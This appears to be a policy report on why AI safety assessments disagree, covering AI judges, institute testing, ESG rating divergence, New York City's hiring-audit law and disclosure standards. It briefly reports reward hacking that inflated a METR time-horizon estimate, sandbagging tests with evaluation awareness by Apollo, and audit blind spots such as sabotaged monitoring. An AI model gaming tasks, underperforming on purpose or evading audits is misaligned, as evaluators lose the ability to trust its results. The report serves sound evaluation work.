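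The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then helped with the request. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model explained the practical requirements and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer as factual and noted the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

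Some disagreements came from differences in the reviewers' local laws. The Canadian institute reviewed the Cantonese answers, including one to a prompt about copying *The Waste Land*. The test's designers had meant the request to be illegal, but it was lawful in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's copyright expired 50 years after his death in 1965. A reviewer in a country with a 70-year term would have had to judge the request differently.

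Judging agents proved harder, because an agent takes many steps and the grader has to read all of them. In the exercise on fraud and data leaks, Seah and colleagues found that one AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement. As a rough guide, if a judge and a human each passed 35% of tasks, which is about the overall pass rate, a disagreement rate of 36% would correspond to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.2.

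The human reviewers also disagreed with each other. Some forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others were more willing to mark a case as impossible to assess. They disagreed about what counts as harm, for example whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

Replacing one AI judge with another can change the result substantially. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for solutions to science problems that reach the correct answer by an improper shortcut. Three AI models judged the same 300 solutions under the same instructions. Gemini flagged 26.4% and Claude 25.8%, but GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. Combining their judgments gives a result that depends on the voting rule, since a majority of the models flagged 29.5% of the solutions and all three flagged 22.0%.

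A judge may also favour its own maker's models. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used four AI judges. It ranked GPT-5.5 third for safety when the judges voted as a panel, but second when GPT-5.5 was the only judge. Removing any one judge from the panel did not change the ranking. The evidence for favouritism is weaker than the change in rank suggests, because the estimated effect was small and its margin of error included zero.

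Two judges can agree perfectly and still be wrong. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) used AI judges to decide which of two systems was better, and compared their conclusions with humans' on 23 pairs. Two judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, were each right on 22 pairs and wrong on the same one, so asking the second to confirm the first caught no errors. Confirmation did help when one of the judges was poor, but a user who sees only that two judges agree cannot tell which situation applies.

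AI judges are usually measured against human experts, so disagreement among the experts is a deeper problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI responses on mental health. They agreed poorly on every factor, and worst on the highest-stakes items. Their agreement was worse than chance on whether a response kept to proper boundaries and gave ethical disclaimers. The disagreement came from different views on what an AI system should do for a person in distress, which each expert applied consistently, rather than from carelessness. Clearer instructions can help graders who misread a shared standard, but may not help when, as here, the graders hold different standards.

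### Agents tested by different institutes

The cybersecurity part of the agents exercise aimed to find out which settings matter. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two models hacking challenges from two public collections, one with 40 professional-level tasks and the other with 79 easier ones. All three started from the same basic set-up, then each changed one thing at a time: the prompt, the available tools, the limit on how much the model could write, or the temperature, which controls how random its output is.

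Most of these changes made little difference. Removing a tool or adding instructions had no significant effect, and doubling the writing limit produced almost no extra successes. The choice of collection mattered by far the most. A setting matters only if it prevents a model from succeeding where it otherwise would. In the pilot, where small details of the software moved a score by six points, the limit cut off answers that the model could otherwise have completed. In these tests, a longer limit could not help agents that were unable to work out how to solve the task. These tests cover only two models and a handful of variations.

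Temperature did affect one of the models, but the report contradicts itself about which. The statistical analysis found that Model E got worse at higher temperatures and Model F did not, while the list of key findings states the reverse. An assessor who relied on that list would adjust the wrong model.

Two assessors who each ran the test once, with identical settings, could also have reported different tasks as solved by chance alone. Each model attempted every task ten times, and on the easier collection, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but failed them in others. Repeating the test reduced the uncertainty, but runs beyond about the fifth added little.

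The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea came closest to examining the same AI independently of each other. They agreed on the same scenarios, in which agents handled customer support, office work and similar tasks, and nobody tried to trick the agents into leaking data. Each institute then built its own testing pipeline (Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute, 2026). They published their first results in January 2026 and a fuller report in June.

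The early results, as TinyFish summarises them, cover 11 scenarios with ten runs of each per institute. The figures are the share of runs that were both correct and safe:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 40% | 14% | 2% |
| Korea | 8% | 3% | 0% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but Singapore's score for Model A was five times Korea's. TinyFish attributes the gap to differences in the test environments and in the software that connected each model to its tools. A buyer choosing the best of the three models could have used either report, but a regulator who required a score of at least 30% would have approved Model A on Singapore's evidence and rejected it on Korea's.

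The scores could also have shifted for reasons unrelated to either institute's standards. BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage in Realistic Workplace* reports that AI models played the users and that some misled the agents. Human reviewers confirmed the general direction of the results but again disagreed with the AI judges on particular cases.

### When identical tests mislead

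In its first best-practice document, published in July 2026, the Network partly rejects the idea that assessors should all test in the same way to avoid any disagreements caused by differences in method. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* separates generating outputs from scoring them. The Network wants the criteria, marking scheme and grader used in scoring to be the same in every comparison. Otherwise, a difference between two models may only reflect a difference in marking.

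Generation covers everything that leads to the output, such as the prompt and the model's settings. The Network advises evaluators to choose these according to the purpose of the test. They should keep the prompt the same when testing whether it works better with one model than another, but may need different prompts when testing what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model can keep another from performing at its best.

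Suppose two models can both explain how to disable a power grid, and an assessor gives them the same question. The first model answers, and the second misreads the format and produces a useless reply. The assessor reports that the second is safer, but a malicious user who rewrites the question will get the answer from either. Although the assessor tested both models the same way, the test measured how well each model suited one prompt.

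Settings can mislead in the same way. In the cybersecurity exercise, both models ran at the same temperatures, but the second had additional limits on which words it could choose, so the same temperature did not produce the same amount of randomness in both. Seah and colleagues suggest that these limits are why the two models reacted differently to a change in temperature.

But when assessors tailor the test to each model, the score depends partly on their skill and budget, as the nine-point gap in the pilot showed. An assessor can also keep adjusting the prompt until it fits the particular questions in the test, which inflates the score. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups: a few for exploration, typically 70–80% for adjusting the set-up, and the rest for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the last group while they are making adjustments,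 and should record each change and its effect.

Using one grader everywhere makes results consistent, but it also repeats that grader's mistakes. The Network therefore recommends checking AI judges against human verdicts on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges and calculating their agreement. But the work on mental health shows that people may dispute the human verdicts.

One of the Network's recommendations could weaken independence. It tells evaluators to check for a faulty set-up by comparing early results with the developer's own scores or other published ones, and to investigate large discrepancies. This would probably have caught Singapore's problem with the mathematics test. But assessors who look for errors only when their result differs from the developer's will tend to miss errors that bring the two results closer together. The results would then agree partly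 because of how the assessors checked them.

The document covers only automated tests of models, mainly of their capabilities. It leaves out red-teaming, most problems specific to testing agents, and how to interpret results. The institutes' results have differed most in tests of agents, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for further guidance.

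### What sustainability ratings suggest

Investors have faced a similar problem for longer, because agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance often give conflicting ratings. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) measured how much these ratings differ and examined why.

"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" compares six agencies' environmental, social and governance ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The average correlation between two agencies was 0.54, where 1 would mean that their ratings rose and fell together exactly. The closest pair reached 0.71 and the most distant 0.38. Credit ratings, by comparison, have a correlation of 0.99. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters, was 0.55. Researchers usually want at least 0.8, and treat 0.667 as the minimum for even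 tentative conclusions.

To find the causes, Berg and colleagues obtained all 709 indicators behind the ratings and sorted them into 64 categories. They then worked out statistically how each agency turned its category scores into a final rating. This let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

- Measurement contributed 56%. Agencies assessed the same category with different indicators, for example judging labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of court cases.
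- Scope contributed 38%. Some agencies included a category, such as lobbying, that others left out.
- Weight contributed 6%. Agencies differed on how important each category was.

Part of the disagreement over measurement followed a pattern in which an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. The main results held when the researchers used data from 2017 and when they classified the indicators differently.

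If AI assessments are similar, most of the disagreement would remain even after assessors agreed on a list of topics. Two assessors could both examine fairness, robustness and privacy, weight them equally, and still reach different findings because they measured each one differently.

Assessments of trustworthy AI will probably resemble sustainability ratings in some ways, because neither trustworthiness nor sustainability has a single accepted definition, and people's values affect what they include in each. Companies in both fields also have wide discretion over what they disclose. Credit agencies, in contrast, try to predict one fairly clear event, a failure to repay, from accounts that follow mature standards.

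However, these percentages can't be applied to AI, and nobody can calculate the equivalent shares because no six assessors have all rated the same several hundred AI systems. Sustainability agencies mostly collect and combine information about a company, while an AI assessor can often run an experiment and repeat it. When three institutes disagreed about a mathematics score, they found the fault and largely removed the difference. Disagreement over measurement may therefore be easier to reduce in AI, at least for properties that can be tested. Assessing a developer's management or safety culture is more like rating a company's sustainability, and the six agencies agreed least on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30.

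Sustainability ratings also differ from AI assessments in who pays for them. Investors pay for sustainability ratings, so companies cannot shop around for a generous agency, whereas AI developers often pay their own assessors. That could increase disagreement if some assessors are lenient and others strict, or reduce it if competition for clients leads them all to pass nearly everyone. In the second case, the raw rate of agreement would be very high, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from it.

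Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against forcing the agencies to agree, because a standard rating would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate and nobody would have a reason to improve. They also found that the conflicting ratings still contain useful information, especially about the relationship between ESG performance and stock returns. In the 2022 study, Berg and his co-authors suggested instead that regulators harmonise what companies disclose and establish common categories, so that investors can see where two ratings differ.

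## What happened when New York City required independent bias audits?

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. New York became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Auditors must all calculate the same statistics, and employers must publish them, so the case also shows how comparable a common metric makes the results.

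### What the law and its rules demand

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates employers and employment agencies, although most of them lease their software from a vendor. An employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website before using the software and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

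The law covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, interpreted that word narrowly in its 2023 rules. The law applies only if the software's output is the only factor in the decision, carries more weight than any other factor, or overrules conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers can therefore use the same product, and only one may need an audit.

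The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". They disqualify anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, is employed by the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a significant financial interest in either. The rules do not mention the auditor's fee, and they require no qualifications, training or accreditation. Nobody has to review the auditor's work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that auditors must decide for themselves how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

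### The impact ratio

The required statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Auditors calculate this ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and combinations such as Hispanic women. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in American employment practice, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination.

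Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's sample audits, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer that published this figure could keep using the tool without breaking the law, though it might be violating other anti-discrimination laws. Because Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, its "bias audit" is closer to an evaluation than to an audit in the strict sense.

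When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. The researchers worked at Holistic AI, a firm that sells these audits.

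Ratios for small groups are also unreliable. In the city's other sample audit, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but this mostly removes Indigenous applicants from the results.

### Pooled data

An auditor may pool historical data, meaning records of the tool's actual use, from several employers. An employer may rely on the pooled result if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum for an employer's share of the data and do not require a separate ratio for each employer. Even an employer with enough of its own data may choose a pooled audit. If the historical data is too limited for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data from another source and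 explain why.

Pooling can change the ratio considerably:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 70 of 200 (35%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.57 |

The pooled ratio is lower than the ratio at either employer because 80% of the women but only half of the men applied to employer B, which turns down most applicants of both sexes.

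Pooling can even reverse the result. Suppose each employer selects the same percentages of women and men as before, but 400 women and 100 men apply to A, and 100 women and 400 men apply to B. The pooled selection rates are then 35% for women and 26% for men. Men now appear to be at a disadvantage, with a ratio of 0.74, although both employers select women at a lower rate than men.

Readers of an audit report often cannot tell how much of its data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing the Audits* that reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. Pooling data across employers could plausibly explain this, but the researchers could not confirm it.

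### The search for audit reports

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) measured how often job seekers could find the required documents. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

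Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit report and 12 (4%) had posted a notice.

These percentages do not measure how many employers broke the law. An employer with no report may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The employers in the sample were also mostly ones that hire Cornell graduates, so the rest of the job market may differ.

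The published results were very good. The 18 reports included 13 unique ones, which contained 386 impact ratios. Only nine ratios were below 0.80. Selective publication probably explains part of this. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.80 and that some clients had paid for an audit but then declined to post it. One employer had posted a report with low ratios for two groups but removed it before the search began.

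Employers have a financial reason to hide such results, because a low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the city's maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that such a case could cost much more.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a report typically contains dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough for an audit to be included in the 53%. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

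### Auditors at work

For the companion study, *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared clients for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on fixing problems, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. Several combined these services. Others thought an auditor should never give advice, and two who did advise clients refused to call themselves auditors. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the independent auditor, which is hard to reconcile with the final rules.

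Auditors often found it harder to obtain the data than to do the calculation. Vendors usually held the records but had no duty under the law to release them. Many employers had not recorded applicants' sex or race, and auditors often guessed these from names, a practice that Groves and colleagues describe as prohibited. One client with no data on gender assumed an even split. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so thin that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

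Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common these practices were, and some of the researchers had commented on the draft rules. But the published reports contain similar problems. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit in which a random-number function had generated the applicants' scores, and another in which the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither result is evidence of how the tool treats real applicants.

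Auditors even calculated the impact ratio differently. The ratio compares each group with the group selected at the highest rate, so by definition it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Suppose a tool selects 3 of 4 people in one group, 50 of 100 in a second and 40 of 100 in a third. The third group's impact ratio is 0.53 when compared with the first group but 0.80 when compared with the second. The first group makes up less than 2% of the data, so the auditor may omit its ratio, but the rules do not make clear whether the other groups must still be compared with it.

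Missing data adds more uncertainty, because in 83% of the audits the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could shift a ratio by assuming, for each group in turn, that all the unknown applicants belonged to it. If a tool selected 40 of 100 women and the sex of another 50 applicants was unknown, the true rate for women could be from 40 of 150 (27%) to 90 of 150 (60%). If the rate for men was 50%, the ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.20.

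Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

Reports also differed in what they covered, and some contained little more than the required table. By contrast, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who perform these audits, treats checks on governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for a rigorous statistical analysis.

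### The Comptroller's audit and the changes since

The city did little to enforce the law at first. In September 2024, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported about 25 companies with audits and no enforcement actions.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work. State auditors described enforcement as "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They examined 32 companies that the department had also reviewed. They found 17 cases of possible non-compliance, compared with the department's one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

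Both bodies examined the same companies, so the gap in their findings probably reflects how each body examined them rather than differences between employers. The 17 potential violations remain unproven, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate.

The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. When the state's auditors made 12 test calls, the city routed only three correctly. Applicants often do not know that software has screened them, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reprinted in 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), so few were in a position to complain.

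The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which performs bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

The department has since become more aggressive in its enforcement in general, with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that the city was also developing a broader strategy on how AI affects workers and consumers.

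More inspectors would probably find more missing reports. They would also need a standard for the auditor's work before they could act on a careless report, and the 2023 rules contain almost none beyond the required calculations.

### Why the law produced so few reliable audits

The law's narrow scope and the discretion it leaves employers probably explain most of the missing reports. Groves and colleagues found that software vendors had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools covered. Lawyers told Fleischer-Black (*NYC AI Audit Law*) that some employers shelved planned audits after the final rules appeared. Whether a tool is covered depends on how much weight a manager gives its score, which outsiders cannot observe. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it.

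Weak enforcement also contributed. State auditors checked the same companies as the city and found likely violations that the city had missed, so a more careful inspector could have detected some violations even under the narrow definition. Fines were low, so employers had little reason to come forward.

The vague definition of an auditor does more to explain the quality of the existing reports than the absence of others, since an employer that considers itself exempt will not hire any auditor. An accreditation body could have checked whether auditors knew how to choose a comparison group or handle missing data. But some of the weaknesses are in the rules, and a highly competent auditor who followed them could still have published the pooled ratio of 0.57 for employer A.

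### What the common metric achieved

The law made many more audit results public. Disclosure was rare when Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed the field, but several employers have since publicly posted audits of HireVue's tools.

Because the law prescribes the groups and the statistics, Gerchick and colleagues could also combine the work of 11 auditors in one dataset and compare tools, auditors and years. They could not have done this with maturity grades, certificates and narrative reports. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that a mandatory metric was important, provided it suited its purpose.

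A ratio of 0.90 at one employer and 0.80 at another does not show that the first has the fairer tool, because the applicants, the missing data and how the data were pooled may all differ. Employers do not have to publish the same figures for human recruiters, so applicants cannot tell whether they would fare better without the software. Some employers have stopped using these tools in the city, but nobody knows whether that has reduced discrimination.

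The rules require employers to publish the number of applicants and the selection rates along with the ratios, so outsiders can check some of the arithmetic. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table.

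## What must an assessor disclose for its results to be compared?

Readers can compare two assessments only if they know how each assessor reached its result. A newer version of the product, a larger testing budget or a more lenient grader could explain the whole gap between two scores. Even though New York prescribed the statistics, readers often could not tell whose applicants the figures described.

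### What a reader needs to know

| Item | What the assessor should state |
|---|---|
| Scope and exclusions | The systems, uses and risks it examined, and those it left out |
| System version | The exact model, settings, connected tools and active safeguards, with the dates of testing |
| Access | Whether it could only send queries, or could also inspect the model, read internal records and interview staff |
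| Criteria | The requirements, and the result that would have counted as a failure |
| Method | The tasks, the software that ran them, and who or what graded the answers |
| Resources | Staff time, computing budget and the number of attempts at each task |
| Uncertainty | The margin of error, the number of runs and any known weaknesses |
| Payment | Who paid, and any other ties to the assessed party |
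| Editing rights | Who could comment on, cut or block the text, and what changed as a result |

An assessor should disclose what it excluded, because even a correct finding can mislead without that information. For example, readers may assume that a good result for a company's main product applies to the whole company. The assessor should also state which version of the system it assessed, because a developer can make the same model riskier by connecting a new tool or relaxing a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse when an assumption no longer holds.

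An AI agent's test score depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a model that received conflicting scores on the same benchmark. Researchers traced the conflict to different harnesses only after a lengthy investigation.

The budget can matter as much. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test in which the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. An assessor who stopped at 10 million would have reported a much lower score without making a mistake.

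Assessors should also report which results they excluded. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. According to OpenAI, METR's data for GPT-5.4 at first pointed to about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Both figures come from the same runs, so a reader who sees only one needs to know the rule for excluding results.

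### How much a margin of error can change

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. An interval calculated this way would include the model's true success rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. Another model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better.

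The institute compares the two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. It is more accurate to calculate an interval for the gap between the scores:

gap ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. With 100 questions each, the gap of 4 points could plausibly be anything from −6 to +14, so either model could be better. With 1,000 questions each and the same two scores, the range is about 1 to 7 points, so the second model is probably better, even though the separate intervals for the two scores still overlap slightly.

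Readers can do this calculation only if both assessors publish the number of questions. If both models answered the same questions, publishing the result for each question would allow a more precise comparison. The formula omits errors that asking more questions cannot reduce, such as a grader's excessive leniency towards one or both models.

### What the main proposals ask for

The most detailed checklist is by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts and wrote it mainly for the reports that developers publish with new models. It covers question-and-answer tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and has six headings:

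- **Threat relevance:** the danger that the test concerns, the results that would confirm or exclude it, and a sample question with a response.
- **Test construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, where the grading criteria came from, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques for drawing out what the model can do.
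- **Performance:** representative scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how people performed on the test and how the testers recruited them, or another point of comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, what would prove it wrong, predictions about performance in the near future, the time allowed for studying the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

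An example in STREAM shows why such details matter. OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, with open-ended ones to make it harder and more realistic. That probably improved the test, but a reader who did not know about the change might compare the new score with older ones and conclude that the model was weak. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow it fully and still be describing a poor test.

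OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, recommends designing a test around the claim it is meant to support. The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest credible harness and a budget that a capable user might have. To compare two models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. To test a safeguard, the evaluator should use the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could manage.

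The playbook also asks evaluators to report how they checked for problems that distort scores. Besides reward hacking, these include refusals, faulty tasks, test answers in the training data, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had identified the situation as a test. Readers learn more from both findings than from a bare statement that Apollo found little sandbagging.

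OpenAI's own models are among those assessed, and some of its advice serves its interests. It asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. Many of OpenAI's users rely on Codex, so the request is reasonable for OpenAI's models. But a harness built by one developer may work best with that developer's models. The playbook also makes its list of disclosures "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" without specifying who decides what those concerns are.

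The Canadian paper is broader and less technical. It calls for evaluators to disclose their purpose and method, the system they tested, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. Evaluators who use an AI judge should also give its version and instructions, and say how much people checked its verdicts.

| | STREAM | OpenAI's playbook | Canadian paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Threat, and results that would confirm or exclude it | Capability, safeguard or comparison | Question and context of use |
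| System | Exact version and active safeguards | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards | Version, settings and prompts |
| Budget | No separate item | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost | No separate item |
| Uncertainty | Error measures and number of runs | Checks for distorted scores, but no margin of error | Confidence intervals and known limits |
| Comparison with people | Yes, or a reason for omitting it | No item | No item |
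| Ties to the developer | No item | No item | Yes |
| Developer's right to edit | No item | No item | No item |

The last two rows are about the circumstances of an assessment, which matter as much as the test when an assessor depends on the developer for access. *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) focuses on these circumstances and proposes a card with six headings: auditor identity, evaluation scope, methodology, resource access, process integrity and review mechanisms. It argues that even a technically rigorous evaluation can offer little insight if the auditor reports it selectively or unclearly.

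Evaluators have also tried to set terms together. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a network of independent evaluation organisations and a new standard for their work, with speakers from METR, RAND and SecureBio among others. The standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions of access, independence and transparency. A shared minimum could help with the problem O'Neil described of clients refusing to hire auditors who insist on disclosure. It would work only if most credible evaluators followed it, since a developer could otherwise hire one that did not.

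### How far experts agree

In 2026, four groups of stakeholders agreed on 27 evaluation practices in a two-round Delphi study, a method in which experts see the group's answers between rounds and can reconsider their own. The study apparently started from the systematic review of evaluation practices in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), whose findings were put to experts in a Delphi exercise on evaluation standards. *Evaluation Cards* warns that the review leaned towards highly cited work and may under-represent newer or marginal views. Experts who begin with a list drawn from such a review may find it easier to agree on established practices than to notice what is missing.

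Evaluators do not always follow agreed good practice. *Evaluation Cards* also examined reporting across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks and found gaps.

Government institutes also have not settled how uniform reports should be. At a meeting of their international network, the UK AI Security Institute recorded the flexibility of report templates as an open question. The Canadian institute wants templates to stay flexible because rigid ones can encourage gaming. That worry is fair for fixed tests and pass marks, but less convincing for basic facts such as the model version, the budget and the source of payment, which every assessor could report in the same form whatever the method.

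### The AI Assurance Levels

Readers of a full report still have to make hard judgements, such as how to weigh three weeks of technical tests against five months of interviews and records. Accountants summarise the strength of their work as either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, which indicate how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves.

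| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with some filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; decision and incident records; staff interviews | Negligence; selective use of favourable results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
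| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any process or decision; relevant internal messages | Most concealment; major hidden training runs | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several separate teams; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

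At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This conclusion applies to that system, soon goes out of date and provides little information about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that the cost is $300,000 to $600,000, and recommend this level as the minimum for all frontier AI.

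AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, compare written policy with what staff describe, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

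At AAL-3, auditors may look into anything and watch major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company pays them. Their conclusion is very likely to be true, but a reader who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4, which is meant for that reader, borrows from arms-control verification and includes checks on the computer hardware. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

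### Ranking two audits by level

Suppose one auditor spends three weeks giving hacking tasks to developer A's model. Another spends five months at developer B, where it reads release decisions, interviews staff and repeats some of the developer's hacking tests. Both report no serious problem with the risk of cyberattacks. The methods have little in common, but a reader who sees the first audit labelled AAL-1 and the second AAL-2 can tell that the finding about B deserves more weight.

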